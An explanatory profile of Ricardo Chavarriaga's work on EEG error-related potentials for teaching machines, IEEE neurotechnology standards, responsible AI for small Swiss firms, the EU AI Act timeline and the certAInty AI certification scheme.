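# Ricardo Chavarriaga on responsible AI, technical standards and international governance

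## Chavarriaga's career and his research on brain signals of error

Ricardo Chavarriaga is an engineer and computational neuroscientist who works in Switzerland. He spent the first half of his career on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), systems that turn brain activity into commands or information for a machine. He now works mainly on responsible AI, the organisational and technical practices meant to make AI systems trustworthy, lawful and compatible with social values.

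Chavarriaga's staff page at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), *Dr. Ricardo Chavarriaga*, lists a degree in electronics engineering from the Pontificia Universidad Javeriana in Cali, Colombia (1998) and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne (2001–2005). He worked at Idiap, a research institute in Martigny, from 2006 to 2008, then at EPFL again from 2009 to August 2019. He now leads ZHAW's Responsible AI Innovation group.

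Since April 2017 he has also chaired a group on neurotechnologies for brain-machine interfacing at the IEEE Standards Association, the standards-writing arm of a worldwide engineers' organisation. He heads the Swiss office of CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe, a research network now called CAIRNE. The office is listed on ZHAW's page as the Zurich office. CLAIRE Switzerland says it dates from 2020 and that ZHAW's digital programme in Winterthur, in the canton of Zurich, hosted it until 2022. From April 2019 to April 2023 he was a Polymath Fellow of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation for training and research in international security. GCSP's profile, *Dr Ricardo Chavarriaga*, lists the post under its Global Fellowship Initiative.

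Chavarriaga did most of his brain research during his years at Idiap and EPFL, and nearly all of it with José del R. Millán, who led the brain-interface laboratory at EPFL. Much of it concerns whether a machine can learn from the brain's reaction to the machine's mistakes.

### The signal and the method

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In the early 1990s, researchers found that people who press the wrong button in a task requiring quick responses produce a characteristic wave, in which the voltage over the front and centre of the head dips within about a tenth of a second, then rises. Similar waves appeared when people learned that a choice had gone badly, and when they watched another person or a machine make a mistake. Brain-computer interface (BCI) researchers call all of these waves error-related potentials (ErrPs).

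*Errare machinale est* (Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán, 2014), a review of about a decade of this work, describes the usual brain signal after a machine's error as a small peak about 200 milliseconds after the person sees the result, followed by a larger dip at 250 and a larger peak at 320. The differences amount to a few millionths of a volt. Their likely source is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The review acknowledges that "ErrP" is an umbrella term and that neuroscientists have not settled how far the different waves share a common process.

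In most BCIs, the person controls a machine. For example, they imagine moving a hand, and software translates the brain activity into a cursor movement. This takes sustained concentration, and the translation is often wrong. In *To Err Is Human*, Chavarriaga, Ferrez and Millán (2007) instead studied people watching a system they had no control over. In this arrangement, the machine acts on its own and the person evaluates what it does.

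The method starts with calibration. The person watches the machine make a few hundred moves towards a known target, and the experimenters program some of them, commonly one in five, to be wrong. This lets them label the EEG after each move as a response to a correct or a wrong move. Software filters the recording, takes the voltage at a few electrodes from roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds after each move, and fits a classifier that separates the two kinds of response. Once the machine is in use, the classifier processes the EEG once after each action and outputs either a yes-or-no answer on whether the person perceived an error or the probability that they did.

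A system that detects an ErrP can cancel the action, or let it stand and make it less likely next time. In an experiment by Ferrez and Millán that the 2014 review describes, two people steered a cursor by imagining movements, and the cursor stepped back whenever the software detected an ErrP. The share of wrong commands fell from about 30% to under 9%. The second approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward, with the detected error as a negative reward.

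A person could also give such feedback deliberately, by pressing a button after each move. Kim, Kirchner and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning*, point out that doing this continuously is demanding and tiresome, whereas an ErrP arises involuntarily. But an involuntary reaction is also less considered than a rating, and it might reflect only surprise, since programmed errors are usually rare. Chavarriaga and colleagues conclude that rarity affects the signal but does not explain it, because experiments with error rates of 40% and 50% still produced ErrPs, though smaller ones.

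### An illustration

Some invented numbers show what a fallible decoder can contribute. A machine can go left or right. One of the two is wrong, and at the start the odds are even. The machine goes left. Suppose its decoder catches 80% of errors and also raises a false alarm on 20% of correct actions. If it now reports an error, the probability that left is wrong is

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

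A detection is four times as likely after a wrong action as after a right one, so it multiplies the odds that the action was wrong by four. If the machine tries left again and a second, independent detection follows, the odds that left is wrong reach 16 to 1, or about 94%. If no detection follows the second attempt, the odds return to even.

The same decoder works less well for cancelling actions than for learning from them. If the machine already gets 80 actions in 100 right, the decoder catches 16 of the 20 errors but also cancels 16 of the 80 correct actions, so half of its interventions are mistaken. Learning tolerates noise better because it can combine many readings, but this depends on the readings being independent. If the decoder has learned to detect the eye movement that accompanies every leftward step instead of the brain's error signal, further readings will repeat the same mistake.

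### From a cursor to a robot arm

In *Learning from EEG Error-related Potentials in Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Chavarriaga and Millán (2010) recognised 75.8% of wrong actions and 63.2% of correct ones from single readings. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Xavier Fidêncio, Klaes and Iossifidis, 2022) reports that six healthy people watched a cursor move along a line of twenty positions, with error rates of 20% or 40%. The recognition rates are modest, since detecting an error only about doubles the odds that the action was wrong, raising an even chance to 67%. Yet the probability of choosing the correct action approached 1 after about 50 trials. The signals also stayed stable over intervals of 50 to more than 600 days, which matters if a device is to work without constant retuning. The study's main weakness is that the learning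 took place offline, using recorded data, so the cursor did not adapt during the experiment.

The 2014 review found that this was common. Published accuracies were mostly between 70% and 80%, in small groups. Chavarriaga and colleagues called for more live tests and more participants with severe disabilities, the main intended users of BCIs. They cite some encouraging evidence from a spelling experiment in which error correction gave six people with motor disabilities an extra 0.37 bits of information per trial, compared with 0.73 for able-bodied people of similar age.

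Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2015) moved to live learning in *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control*. Twelve able-bodied volunteers taught a cursor, then a simulated robot, then a real robot arm to reach a target that only the volunteer knew. Each device began by moving at random and received a reward of +1 or −1 after every move, depending on whether the decoder detected an error signal in the volunteer's brain activity. The decoder's single-trial accuracy averaged about 73%. In 100 moves the devices reached 12 to 13 targets on average, compared with about two expected from random movement. The two robots also learned targets not used in calibration, without the decoder being retrained. To check whether the decoder was relying on eye movements, the group tested whether the same classifier could tell the directions of movement apart,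 and it did no better than chance.

All these machines moved in discrete steps, so the software knew exactly when to look for a reaction. A real arm moves continuously, and the moment at which a watcher starts to disapprove varies. Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, studied this harder case with thirteen able-bodied participants. Eight watched a robot arm sweep past a wine glass, and five more used it to pick up and place objects on a cluttered table. The robot avoided obstacles by itself but had to learn how far from the obstacles each person wanted it to stay.

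Participants held a joystick and released it when they expected a collision. The researchers trained each decoder on the EEG around those releases. In the learning phase, they weighted each trajectory by one minus the probability of an ErrP, so trajectories that provoked no reaction counted heavily. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that would explain these examples of behaviour, and generated the next trajectory from that reward. Three to five trajectories were enough to start.

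Accuracy was 83% when the software was given the point to check and 70% when it had to monitor the arm continuously. Even so, corrections fell from 60 in 224 trials to 9 in 336 in the first experiment, and from 41 in 192 to 24 in 320 in the second. Part of the reason is that the decoder assigned graded weights. In one case it gave three similar paths weights of 0.91, 0.81 and 0.35, and the low outlier barely changed the result. I would not attribute the whole fall to brain signals, because the robot's initial avoidance settings were random and any sensible default would presumably have needed fewer corrections. Better evidence for their role is that the learned settings differed between people and resembled those each person had accepted during calibration.

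Iwane, Sobolewski and colleagues (2023), in *EEG error-related potentials encode magnitude of errors and individual perceptual thresholds*, tested whether the signal also reflects the size of a mistake. Sixteen people steered a cursor by joystick over three sessions, and in 30% of trials the software secretly rotated the cursor's direction. The response grew with the angle up to about 30 degrees and then levelled off. In the second session, a decoder trained on data from about six weeks earlier monitored the signal continuously. It detected 35% of 20-degree rotations, 60% of 40-degree ones and 72% of 60-degree ones, and raised no false alarm in 95% of undisturbed trials.

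### Later work and the limits of the idea

Other groups have since applied the method to more complicated machines. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports that a seven-jointed robot arm learned faster among obstacles when decoded ErrPs supplemented an ordinary reward for success. Chavarriaga's own later EEG work includes a 2025 study with Sultana and colleagues, which ZHAW lists as an out-of-the-lab evaluation of dry EEG, which needs no conductive gel. The study concerned imagined movement, so it helps assess whether the equipment works outside the laboratory but not whether error signals can be detected there. In *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026) found thirteen studies that used ErrPs while people worked with robots, all in laboratories, with average detection accuracies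 from 54% to 87.2%.

Noise is the most obvious obstacle outside the laboratory. Accuracy also drops as tasks become more complex, and a false alarm that delays a cursor by one step could stop a wheelchair in a doorway. Studies that Chavarriaga co-authored in 2020 and 2023 found that EEG decoders are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

Calibration is a second drawback, because each person's signals differ. Training took 25 minutes on average in the 2015 experiments and up to 45. The 2023 results suggest that a person need not repeat it at every session, though new users would still need an initial calibration. Xavier Fidêncio and colleagues describe a system that calibrated itself while working out the user's target. In tests with eight people, it reached more correct targets than a conventionally calibrated system (6.88 against 3.97 on average), but also more wrong ones (1.50 against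 0.10). It also needed a known, finite list of possible targets. In the robot-arm study, the calibration labels came from people releasing a joystick, which someone with severe paralysis could not do.

Participants in the 2023 study began to report rotations with confidence at about 12 degrees on average, and the decoder's output followed each person's threshold fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.60). This is a problem for supervision, because a machine that relies on a person's ErrPs will tend to miss the errors that the person misses. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026) confirmed the pattern, in work without Chavarriaga, in *Brain‐Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*. Among sixteen people who trained with ordinary feedback, the later, positive part of the ErrP averaged 1.46 microvolts for 6-degree rotations that they noticed and 0.43 for those they missed.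 Training can improve detection somewhat. Another sixteen people received feedback from their own ErrPs, and by the fifth day they judged 90% of the 6-degree trials correctly, against 77% in the first group.

Attention also affects the strength of the signal. Achanccaray and colleagues cite experiments in which mental workload and boredom weakened it, and according to the 2014 review, people tend to produce smaller ErrPs when they monitor a device than when they control it. Acting as a critic takes the user less effort, but it may therefore also weaken the signal the machine depends on.

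Even a clear signal takes time to decode. In the 2023 study, the decoder needed about 0.85 seconds to report a rotation, while participants had begun to correct the cursor by hand after 0.3 seconds. Iwane and colleagues suggest that the delay would matter less to people whose disabilities prevent such quick corrections. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) proposes addressing the delay with a model that predicts the brain response from images of the scene, so it needs no live EEG. The drawback is that the feedback then comes from predicted reactions instead of those of the person present.

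Finally, an ErrP indicates that something is wrong but not what the machine should do instead. With two options this hardly matters, because rejecting one selects the other, but with more the machine has to search. In the 2015 experiments, the cursor, which could only go left or right, eventually took about 1.2 times the minimum number of steps to reach its practice targets, while the robots, which had four directions to choose from, took about twice the minimum. Batzianoulis and colleagues narrowed the search by having the robot plan safe paths itself and using the user's preferences only to choose among them. This approach works when engineers can specify in advance what makes an alternative acceptable.

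## Technical standards for neurotechnology

The decoder in the robot-arm study scored higher when the software was given the moment to check than when it had to check continuously. Both scores are correct, and a company could advertise either. A hospital choosing between two such decoders would need to know that both makers had run the same test.

A technical standard is a published specification or practice that interested parties have agreed on, such as the shape of a plug or the way to measure a battery's capacity. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A powered leg brace, for example, could injure its wearer if the motor pushes too hard. The ethical principle that engineers should avoid harm does not specify how hard the motor may push, and a law banning the sale of unsafe braces usually does not either. A standard can set that limit and describe how to test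 whether a brace stays within it. A laboratory may already have its own limit, but that limit is not a standard because no other laboratory has agreed to it.

Regulators often rely on standards. *A Roadmap Towards Standards for Neurally Controlled End Effectors* (Paek, Brantley and colleagues, 2021) lists standards for makers of exoskeletons, prostheses and similar devices, drawn from those the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had required approved products to meet.

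### What the IEEE group does

The group that Chavarriaga chairs grew out of meetings in 2016. In 2017, Chavarriaga, Carey and colleagues reported that participants at one of these meetings wanted to start with a common vocabulary. They also found existing data formats unsuitable for closed-loop BCIs, in which the person and the device respond to each other.

The IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA) launched the group in May 2017, with members from universities, companies and regulatory agencies. According to IEEE SA's *Neurotechnologies for Brain-Machine Interfacing*, the group's job is to survey existing standards, identify gaps and suggest how to fill them. Neurotechnology here means devices and procedures that record, analyse or change the activity of the nervous system.

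The group can propose a standard but cannot issue one. IEEE SA's standards board must first authorise a project. A separate working group then drafts the text and puts it to a ballot, and the board decides whether to approve the draft.

### The argument for standards

The group's case starts with the makeup of a BCI, which combines sensors, decoding software and an output device, such as a wheelchair or a robotic hand. Chavarriaga, Soman and colleagues (2020) write that these are usually a mix of custom-built and commercial parts, often put together ad hoc.

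Neurotechnology components are hard to combine or compare while their makers use different terms and tests. *The BCI Glossary* (2021) describes how users, clinicians and engineers attach different meanings to the same words, which makes it impossible to compare systems and their performance. Paek and colleagues give the example of "active" devices. In rehabilitation, the term has traditionally meant a device that the patient drives voluntarily, but a 2019 standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) applies "active controlled" even to systems in which the robot alone is in control.

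The parts of a thought-controlled exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs, may not work together if one company makes the EEG cap, another the decoder and a third the robotic legs. The decoder might send a continuously changing knee angle while the robotic legs accept only commands such as "walk" and "stop". Even if the commands match, the clocks in the cap and the robotic legs may be out of sync, and the group found no established standard for synchronising them. The decoder also needs data on whether the wearer is sitting or standing when it starts. Paek and colleagues want a common protocol that would let a user swap one pair of robotic legs for another and get the same behaviour.

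Safety is a harder problem because exoskeletons typically share control with the wearer. The wearer decides to walk, and the device's software carries out the movement. If the decoder outputs "stop" in mid-stride, stopping at once could topple the wearer, but continuing could make them walk into a table. Paek and colleagues call for a standard way to decide which command takes priority. They also criticise studies that rated the risk of falls as low merely because nobody fell, or because a harness or staff member caught the participant.

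Testing each part separately would not show how the whole system performs. Suppose, for illustration, that the cap delivers a usable signal 95% of the time, the decoder reads 90% of usable signals correctly, and the legs carry out 98% of commands correctly. If these failures are independent, the exoskeleton does what the wearer intended about 84% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98), a figure that appears in none of the three makers' specifications.

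The group infers from this that regulators and manufacturers lack agreed criteria for safety and effectiveness, and that useful devices therefore reach patients late or not at all. This part of the argument is weaker, partly because regulators already have some criteria. The FDA has a device class for exoskeletons, with special controls. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a 2025 review of systems that stimulate the nervous system, cites guidance on testing implanted BCIs but finds no clear guidance on which functions are essential. The group's 2020 and 2021 papers give no example of a device that a missing standard delayed or kept off the market. Paek and colleagues note that no BCI-controlled wheelchair was on sale in the United States, but false alarms and long calibration sessions could explain that just as well.

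### The 2020 roadmap

The group published its findings in February 2020. IEEE's *Standards Roadmap* (2020) is 100 pages long and includes a survey of opinion in the field. It divides a BCI into five areas, some of which existing standards cover much more fully than others.

| Area | What already exists | What the group found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Standards for the common types; the best-covered area | Synchronisation between modules; clinical-level requirements for consumer sensors |
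| Output devices | Standards for electrical and mechanical safety | Clear terms for brain control, communication protocols, rules for shared control |
| Data | Many competing file formats and software frameworks | Common formats for closed-loop use; adequate privacy and security |
| User needs | General standards for usability | Versions specific to BCIs; guidelines for matching a system to a patient |
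| Performance | Accuracy and other measures from machine learning | Tests of the whole system in its intended use |

The group's top priorities were safety, security and privacy, and it identified terminology and performance testing as areas that needed new standards. Chavarriaga and colleagues wanted separate performance measures for signal quality and for the accuracy of the complete system. They observed that developers usually test components in simulations or on recorded data, as in the early error-signal experiments.

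In *Standardization of Neurotechnology for Brain-Machine Interfacing* (2021), Chavarriaga, Cary and colleagues condensed the general recommendations into five. They called for more effort to explain the benefits of standards to researchers, and for users, clinicians and regulators to help write them. They recommended that new standards build on existing rules for medical and information technology, and on what scientists already do to share data and make results reproducible. The standards should also come in modules that serve both consumer and clinical products, and fit with regulation, ethics and soft law (agreed principles that are not legally binding).

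The recommendation on consumer sensors is the most contestable. The group wants them to meet safety and performance standards consistent with those for clinical devices, because people increasingly use consumer data to make decisions about their health. Some participants in the 2016 meeting had also argued that mass production to clinical standards would make medical equipment cheaper. But the extra testing would cost money, and a small maker of meditation headbands would find it harder to pay for than a large electronics company would.

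A more general objection is that the field is too young. According to *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, stimulators are hard to standardise because the technology is still changing quickly, so experts do not yet agree on what the devices should do. A standard written too early could lock in today's electrodes or commands, and anyone with a better idea would have to work around it.

The group described the roadmap as a "living document" and recommended updating it regularly as the science changes. It also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. Paek and colleagues acknowledge a case for keeping any standard for output devices narrow, to leave room for innovation.

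These replies are convincing for standards on vocabulary and reporting. A rule that researchers must state what their electrodes are made of leaves them free to choose any material. The replies are less convincing for communication protocols, which are useful only while everyone uses compatible versions. Making protocols easy to update protects innovation, but an update can also stop the cap from communicating with the legs.

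In 2023 Chavarriaga sponsored a student project that took up the roadmap's recommendation that standards be easy to update. Beck, Chantre and colleagues (2023) built a searchable database of more than 50 standards, described in *Developing a Web-Based Neurotechnology Standards Dashboard*. The database helps developers find the relevant standard, but it does not shorten the years that a working group may need to write or revise one.

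### Three unfinished standards

The group's work led to several drafting projects. P2731, on terminology, addresses the need that participants had ranked first in 2016. According to IEEE SA's *Standard for a Unified Terminology for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, P2731 will contain a glossary, a general model that can describe any BCI, and a list of the information that data files should hold. Existing files often omit details that researchers need to combine recordings from different databases. The board authorised the project in September 2018. Eight years later, IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Standard for a Unified Terminology for Brain-Computer Interfaces* still listed it as a draft.

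In March 2022 the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) set up a joint committee on BCIs. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), it has since published a vocabulary, a collection of use cases and a data format for non-invasive recordings. The vocabulary came out in September 2025, ahead of P2731. The committee had asked for it to be free, but ISO (2025) lists it at 135 Swiss francs. The committee's remit excludes implants and medical applications, so P2731 could still fill a gap. However, if the two vocabularies define the same words differently, they will add to the confusion they were meant to remove.

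The ISO/IEC committee also illustrates the objection that standards favour those who can afford to attend meetings. It holds two plenary meetings a year, each lasting several days. Since September 2023 it has met in Hangzhou, Tianjin, Sydney, Seongnam, New Delhi and Milan, with 50 to 65 people at each meeting, some online. A large company can spare an engineer for this more easily than a start-up or a patients' organisation can. Eleven countries are full members, none in Africa or Latin America.

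IEEE's groups are easier to join. P2731 admits people as members, non-voting members or observers, and Chavarriaga's group has repeatedly invited users and clinicians to contribute, although being invited does not mean being paid for their time. Of the twelve listed speakers at the 2016 meeting, five came from companies, four from universities and none from a patients' organisation.

P2794 concerns what researchers should report when they publish a study of a neural interface in living people or animals. *Preliminary Minimum Reporting Requirements for In-Vivo Neural Interface Research* (2021), the working group's first proposal, dealt with implants. The group argues that the field needs a standard because its publications double every 4.2 years and inconsistent reporting makes the results hard to reproduce or pool. It wants minimal requirements, to preserve freedom of design. It now plans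 a "trial-use" standard, which lets IEEE gather comments before settling on a full version and is a sensible answer to the worry about immature technology.

In December 2025 the IEEE SA board extended the P2794 project until 31 December 2026 (IEEE SA, 2025). IEEE SA's *IEEE Draft Trial-Use Standard for Reporting Standards for in vivo Neural Interface Research* still listed it as a draft in September 2026, so the project will need approval or another extension before the current one ends.

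P7700, a recommended practice for the responsible design and development of neurotechnology, came from IEEE's neuroethics work. Laura Cabrera chairs its working group and Chavarriaga is vice-chair. P7700 is a "socio-technical" standard, meaning it guides developers in considering a device's effects on people and society but does not specify the device itself. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had already issued recommendations, mainly for policymakers and medical uses. Chavarriaga's IEEE group had contributed to an earlier OECD working paper, *Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology Enterprises* (2019). P7700 is meant to turn such principles into steps engineers can follow.

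Cabrera told IEEE in 2024 that the text would offer how-to guidance, criteria for evaluating each suggested process, and case studies. She also said participation had fluctuated. The core members came from the United States, Switzerland, Italy, Spain, Argentina and Japan. She hoped to begin the ballot in early 2026 and publish in early 2027. In February, IEEE Brain's *IEEE Advances Responsible Neurotechnology Standard* (2026) repeated the early 2027 publication date. None of the three projects appears among the new standards that IEEE SA (2026) approved between June and September.

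P7700 could matter most for consumer headbands and headphones that record brain activity, since these fall outside the rules for medical devices. It is also the project most open to the criticism that it turns ethical questions into a checklist. A company could document that it had consulted users about a headband that monitors employees' attention, and still sell it to employers whose staff cannot realistically refuse to wear it. Cabrera suggested that developers might mention compliance when they apply for research funding, which would give them a reason to complete the steps whether or not the answers changed the design. The case studies and the emphasis on process may encourage more thought than a list of boxes would, but how much will depend on whether the criteria cover what a developer changed because of the consultation.

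### From devices to data and research methods

In the roadmap, Chavarriaga and colleagues also judged that existing standards did too little to protect the privacy and security of brain recordings, which researchers need to pool to make progress. Chavarriaga's *Standards for Neurotechnology* lists two later papers on this subject alongside the group's own documents.

Neuroscience projects cross borders, but laws and ethical rules on data sharing differ between countries. *International Data Governance for Neuroscience* (2021), by Eke and colleagues, proposes principles for an international framework that would help researchers and databases work within all of them. *Towards a Governance Framework for Brain Data* (2022), by Ienca and colleagues, also covers data from outside medicine and combines four kinds of measure: binding regulation, ethics and soft law, responsible innovation, and human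 rights. Technical standards have a smaller part in this framework than in the roadmap. A common file format can record what a person consented to, but it cannot determine whether an employer or insurer should have the file.

Chavarriaga's more recent work in this area concerns how researchers analyse the data. Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist* in response to retractions in several sciences, where researchers had misused machine learning or tested their models improperly.

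Suppose ten people each provide 100 EEG recordings, and researchers train a decoder on 80 from each person and test it on the other 20. A high score shows that the decoder works for these ten people, but it might not work for an eleventh, because brain signals differ so much between individuals. To find out, the researchers would have to test it on people whose recordings were left out of the training data altogether.

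A checklist suits this problem better than it suits the ethics of workplace monitoring, because a reader can check whether the same people appear in both sets of data. It also applies to any decoder, so it avoids the risk of locking in one design. But like the IEEE standards, it is voluntary, so its effect will depend on whether journals and reviewers ask for it.

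## Responsible AI, certification and the law in Switzerland and the EU

Small companies that buy AI products often have nobody who knows what to ask about them, whereas journals and reviewers can at least ask a laboratory how it tested a decoder. Chavarriaga wrote about such companies in June 2026 in KMU-Magazin, a Swiss magazine for small and medium-sized firms.

Chavarriaga defines responsible AI as covering a system's development, introduction and operation. The measures range from management processes, such as risk assessment, to technical methods, such as measuring a model's reliability. He writes that they go far beyond ethics audits.

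Suppose a firm wants software to sort job applications. An ethics auditor might check once whether the sorting is fair. A lawyer would check it against employment and data protection law. Quality control would test whether the software meets its specification, even if that means imitating the firm's past hiring, including its prejudices. Responsible AI in Chavarriaga's sense covers all of these checks. It also starts earlier, while the firm can still decide against automating the task, and continues for as long as the software is in use.

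On his website, Chavarriaga lists principles for responsible innovation in new technologies generally. Developers should first consider whether a product is morally justified and proportionate, given its known risks and benefits. Because some risks appear only after launch, they should keep monitoring the product's effects and reducing any harm. He wants the law to protect users and define who is liable if an unknown risk causes harm.

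### The argument against waiting

In the magazine article, Chavarriaga argues that AI is unusually hard for small firms to assess. Generative systems, which produce text or images, sometimes invent facts, make it hard to see how they reach an answer, and may answer the same question differently when asked again. A few trials therefore show little about how reliable a system is. If a customer-service chatbot gives wrong answers 2% of the time, a firm that tests it with 50 questions has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times).

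Chavarriaga writes that firms that overestimate their own abilities invest in pilot projects that never become useful, while firms that underestimate AI miss opportunities. Building a custom system is expensive, but buying a ready-made one means giving up some control over data protection, security and future costs.

Many firms are waiting to see what the law will require. Chavarriaga thinks this exposes them to more risk and makes eventual compliance more expensive and less effective. He recommends that firms start with four questions instead of a long rulebook: what problem the AI should solve, which data it will use, who is responsible, and how the firm will check quality, safety and benefit.

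Chavarriaga gives no figures for the cost of waiting, which must vary. If a firm could document its training data now for 10,000 francs or reconstruct the records later for 40,000, documenting now would be cheaper on average when the chance of needing the records is above one in four. The case for an expensive certificate is weaker, because the rules behind it may change before anyone asks to see it.

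Chavarriaga also expects responsible AI to help businesses by making assessments cheaper, sales to cautious buyers easier and market entry faster. The article contains no case in which the responsible choice loses money. If the firm with the job applications found that its software disadvantaged older candidates, and that repairing it would cost more than it saved, the firm would have a financial reason to keep quiet. Chavarriaga's principle of proportionality would be a reason to withdraw the software, but a firm under pressure may need to be legally required to do so.

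### The AI Act and the Swiss plan

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Swiss firms must comply when they sell such systems in the EU. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

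According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the EU wanted companies to have standards and guidelines before the duties began. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment also simplifies documentation for smaller firms. A small firm that hurried to be ready for August 2026 therefore did the work sixteen months early, and perhaps did more than it needed to. This counts against Chavarriaga's warning about waiting, but not for every duty. Another law firm, COBALT, points out that the Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. They include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, so a firm with a chatbot could not safely wait.

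Much of the practical detail will come from JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its first standard for the Act, a quality management standard covering how a provider of high-risk AI organises governance, documentation and control over a system's life. The tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's legal effect from 14 October, after the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that citation gives a standard "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that a firm following it meets the parts of the Act the standard covers.

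Other standards are still being developed. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May. The standard on cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*) is planned for January 2027, and the one on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*), for May 2027. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on drafts that do well in consultation and address the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Firms get guidance sooner, but they may have to adjust to a second version soon afterwards.

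Switzerland has no general AI law. *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), a report by the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), set out three options: continue regulating AI sector by sector, ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, or ratify it and also follow the EU's AI Act. According to the report, the last option would ease exports but bring heavy regulation. In February 2025 the government chose the second option and ordered a draft of the necessary changes to Swiss law by the end of 2026.

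*Switzerland* (2025), an analysis by the Swiss law firm VISCHER, concluded that private companies did not need to act in the short or medium term because the changes would take years. The firm also observed that companies still talk about "responsible" AI mainly for their reputation, or because they want principles that work in more than one jurisdiction. The second motive fits Chavarriaga's argument quite well. A Swiss exporter cannot tell how far Swiss and EU rules will differ, but under either set of rules it will need to know what data its system used.

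In the article and in his remarks on certification, Chavarriaga discusses uncertainty about the rules and the possibility that they will diverge. He takes no position there on whether the AI Act is a good law.

### From a legal requirement to a number

A company can have well-organised quality management and still sell an inaccurate model. From November 2022 to December 2024, Chavarriaga led a project on how to assess the AI system itself. ZHAW's *certAInty* lists the project's budget as 753,657 francs and its partner as CertX, a certification company in Fribourg. Innosuisse, the Swiss innovation agency, co-financed the project.

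The project's main product is a certification scheme, a set of requirements that an independent body can check before it issues a certificate. Denzel, Brunner and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems* how they derived it from 38 laws, standards and guidelines. They found that existing certification programmes describe processes in detail but are vague about which technical tests to run.

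The scheme breaks each broad legal requirement into objectives and gives each objective one or more "means of compliance", which can be processes, documents or technical tests. Denzel and colleagues demonstrate the scheme on software that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They trained the model themselves on a public collection of 25,331 images in nine diagnostic categories.

The group started from the legal requirement of robustness. One objective of this requirement is to verify the model under all the conditions in which it is supposed to work. For a skin camera, these include electronic noise and changes in lighting, so the means of compliance is to test the model on disturbed images. The group set a realistic range for each disturbance, then simulated 1,000 disturbed versions of every test image at each level. They measured accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap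 between how confident the model is and how often it is right.

| Disturbance | Mean accuracy | 95% interval | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, lower level | 71.3% | ± 13 points | 0.10 |
| Noise, higher level | 69.7% | ± 21 points | 0.16 |
| Brightness, lower level | 72.6% | ± 7 points | 0.09 |
| Brightness, higher level | 71.1% | ± 15 points | 0.14 |
| Both, lower level | 69.1% | ± 29 points | 0.18 |
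| Both, higher level | 67.5% | ± 35 points | 0.21 |

Mean accuracy varies by only about five points, but calibration error more than doubles. With both disturbances at the higher level, the model's confidence is off by 21 percentage points on average, which matters to a doctor deciding whether to rely on it. The widest interval warrants caution because it runs from 32.5% to 102.5%, and accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The higher brightness level is only two thirds of the way to the group's limit, so the table may not show the worst case.

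The last step is a verdict, which requires a pass mark. Another objective requires the applicant to choose performance measures and goals, and the certifier compares the results with those goals. Denzel and colleagues state no goal for the skin-lesion model and report no verdict. In the later version of the scheme, the applicant must state the expected performance and justify the choice of measures. The verdict then depends heavily on how firmly the certifier questions an easy target.

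Even a demanding target can fail to measure the harm that matters. If a test set has 1,000 images, including 50 melanomas, two models could each classify 700 images correctly while one recognises 45 of the melanomas and the other only 10. The second model would send far more people home with an untreated cancer. A certifier could require a separate score for melanomas, but someone would first have to recognise the need for one.

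Transparency is harder to quantify. To assess it, the group used SHAP, a method that colours each part of an image according to how much it supported the model's answer. On one melanoma, the coloured map seemed broadly to match the signs that doctors look for, such as an irregular border, but this was a visual judgement of a single case.

Such a map could also make a doctor trust the model more without making it more reliable. Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness consists of the properties that would justify it. Chavarriaga co-wrote *Finding consensus on trust in AI in health care* (2025) with seventeen others. The distinction between trust and trustworthiness also matters for certification. He told ZHAW that a certificate from an accredited body "builds trust, accelerates adoption", but both effects are desirable only if the tests behind the certificate are good.

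### What the scheme covers

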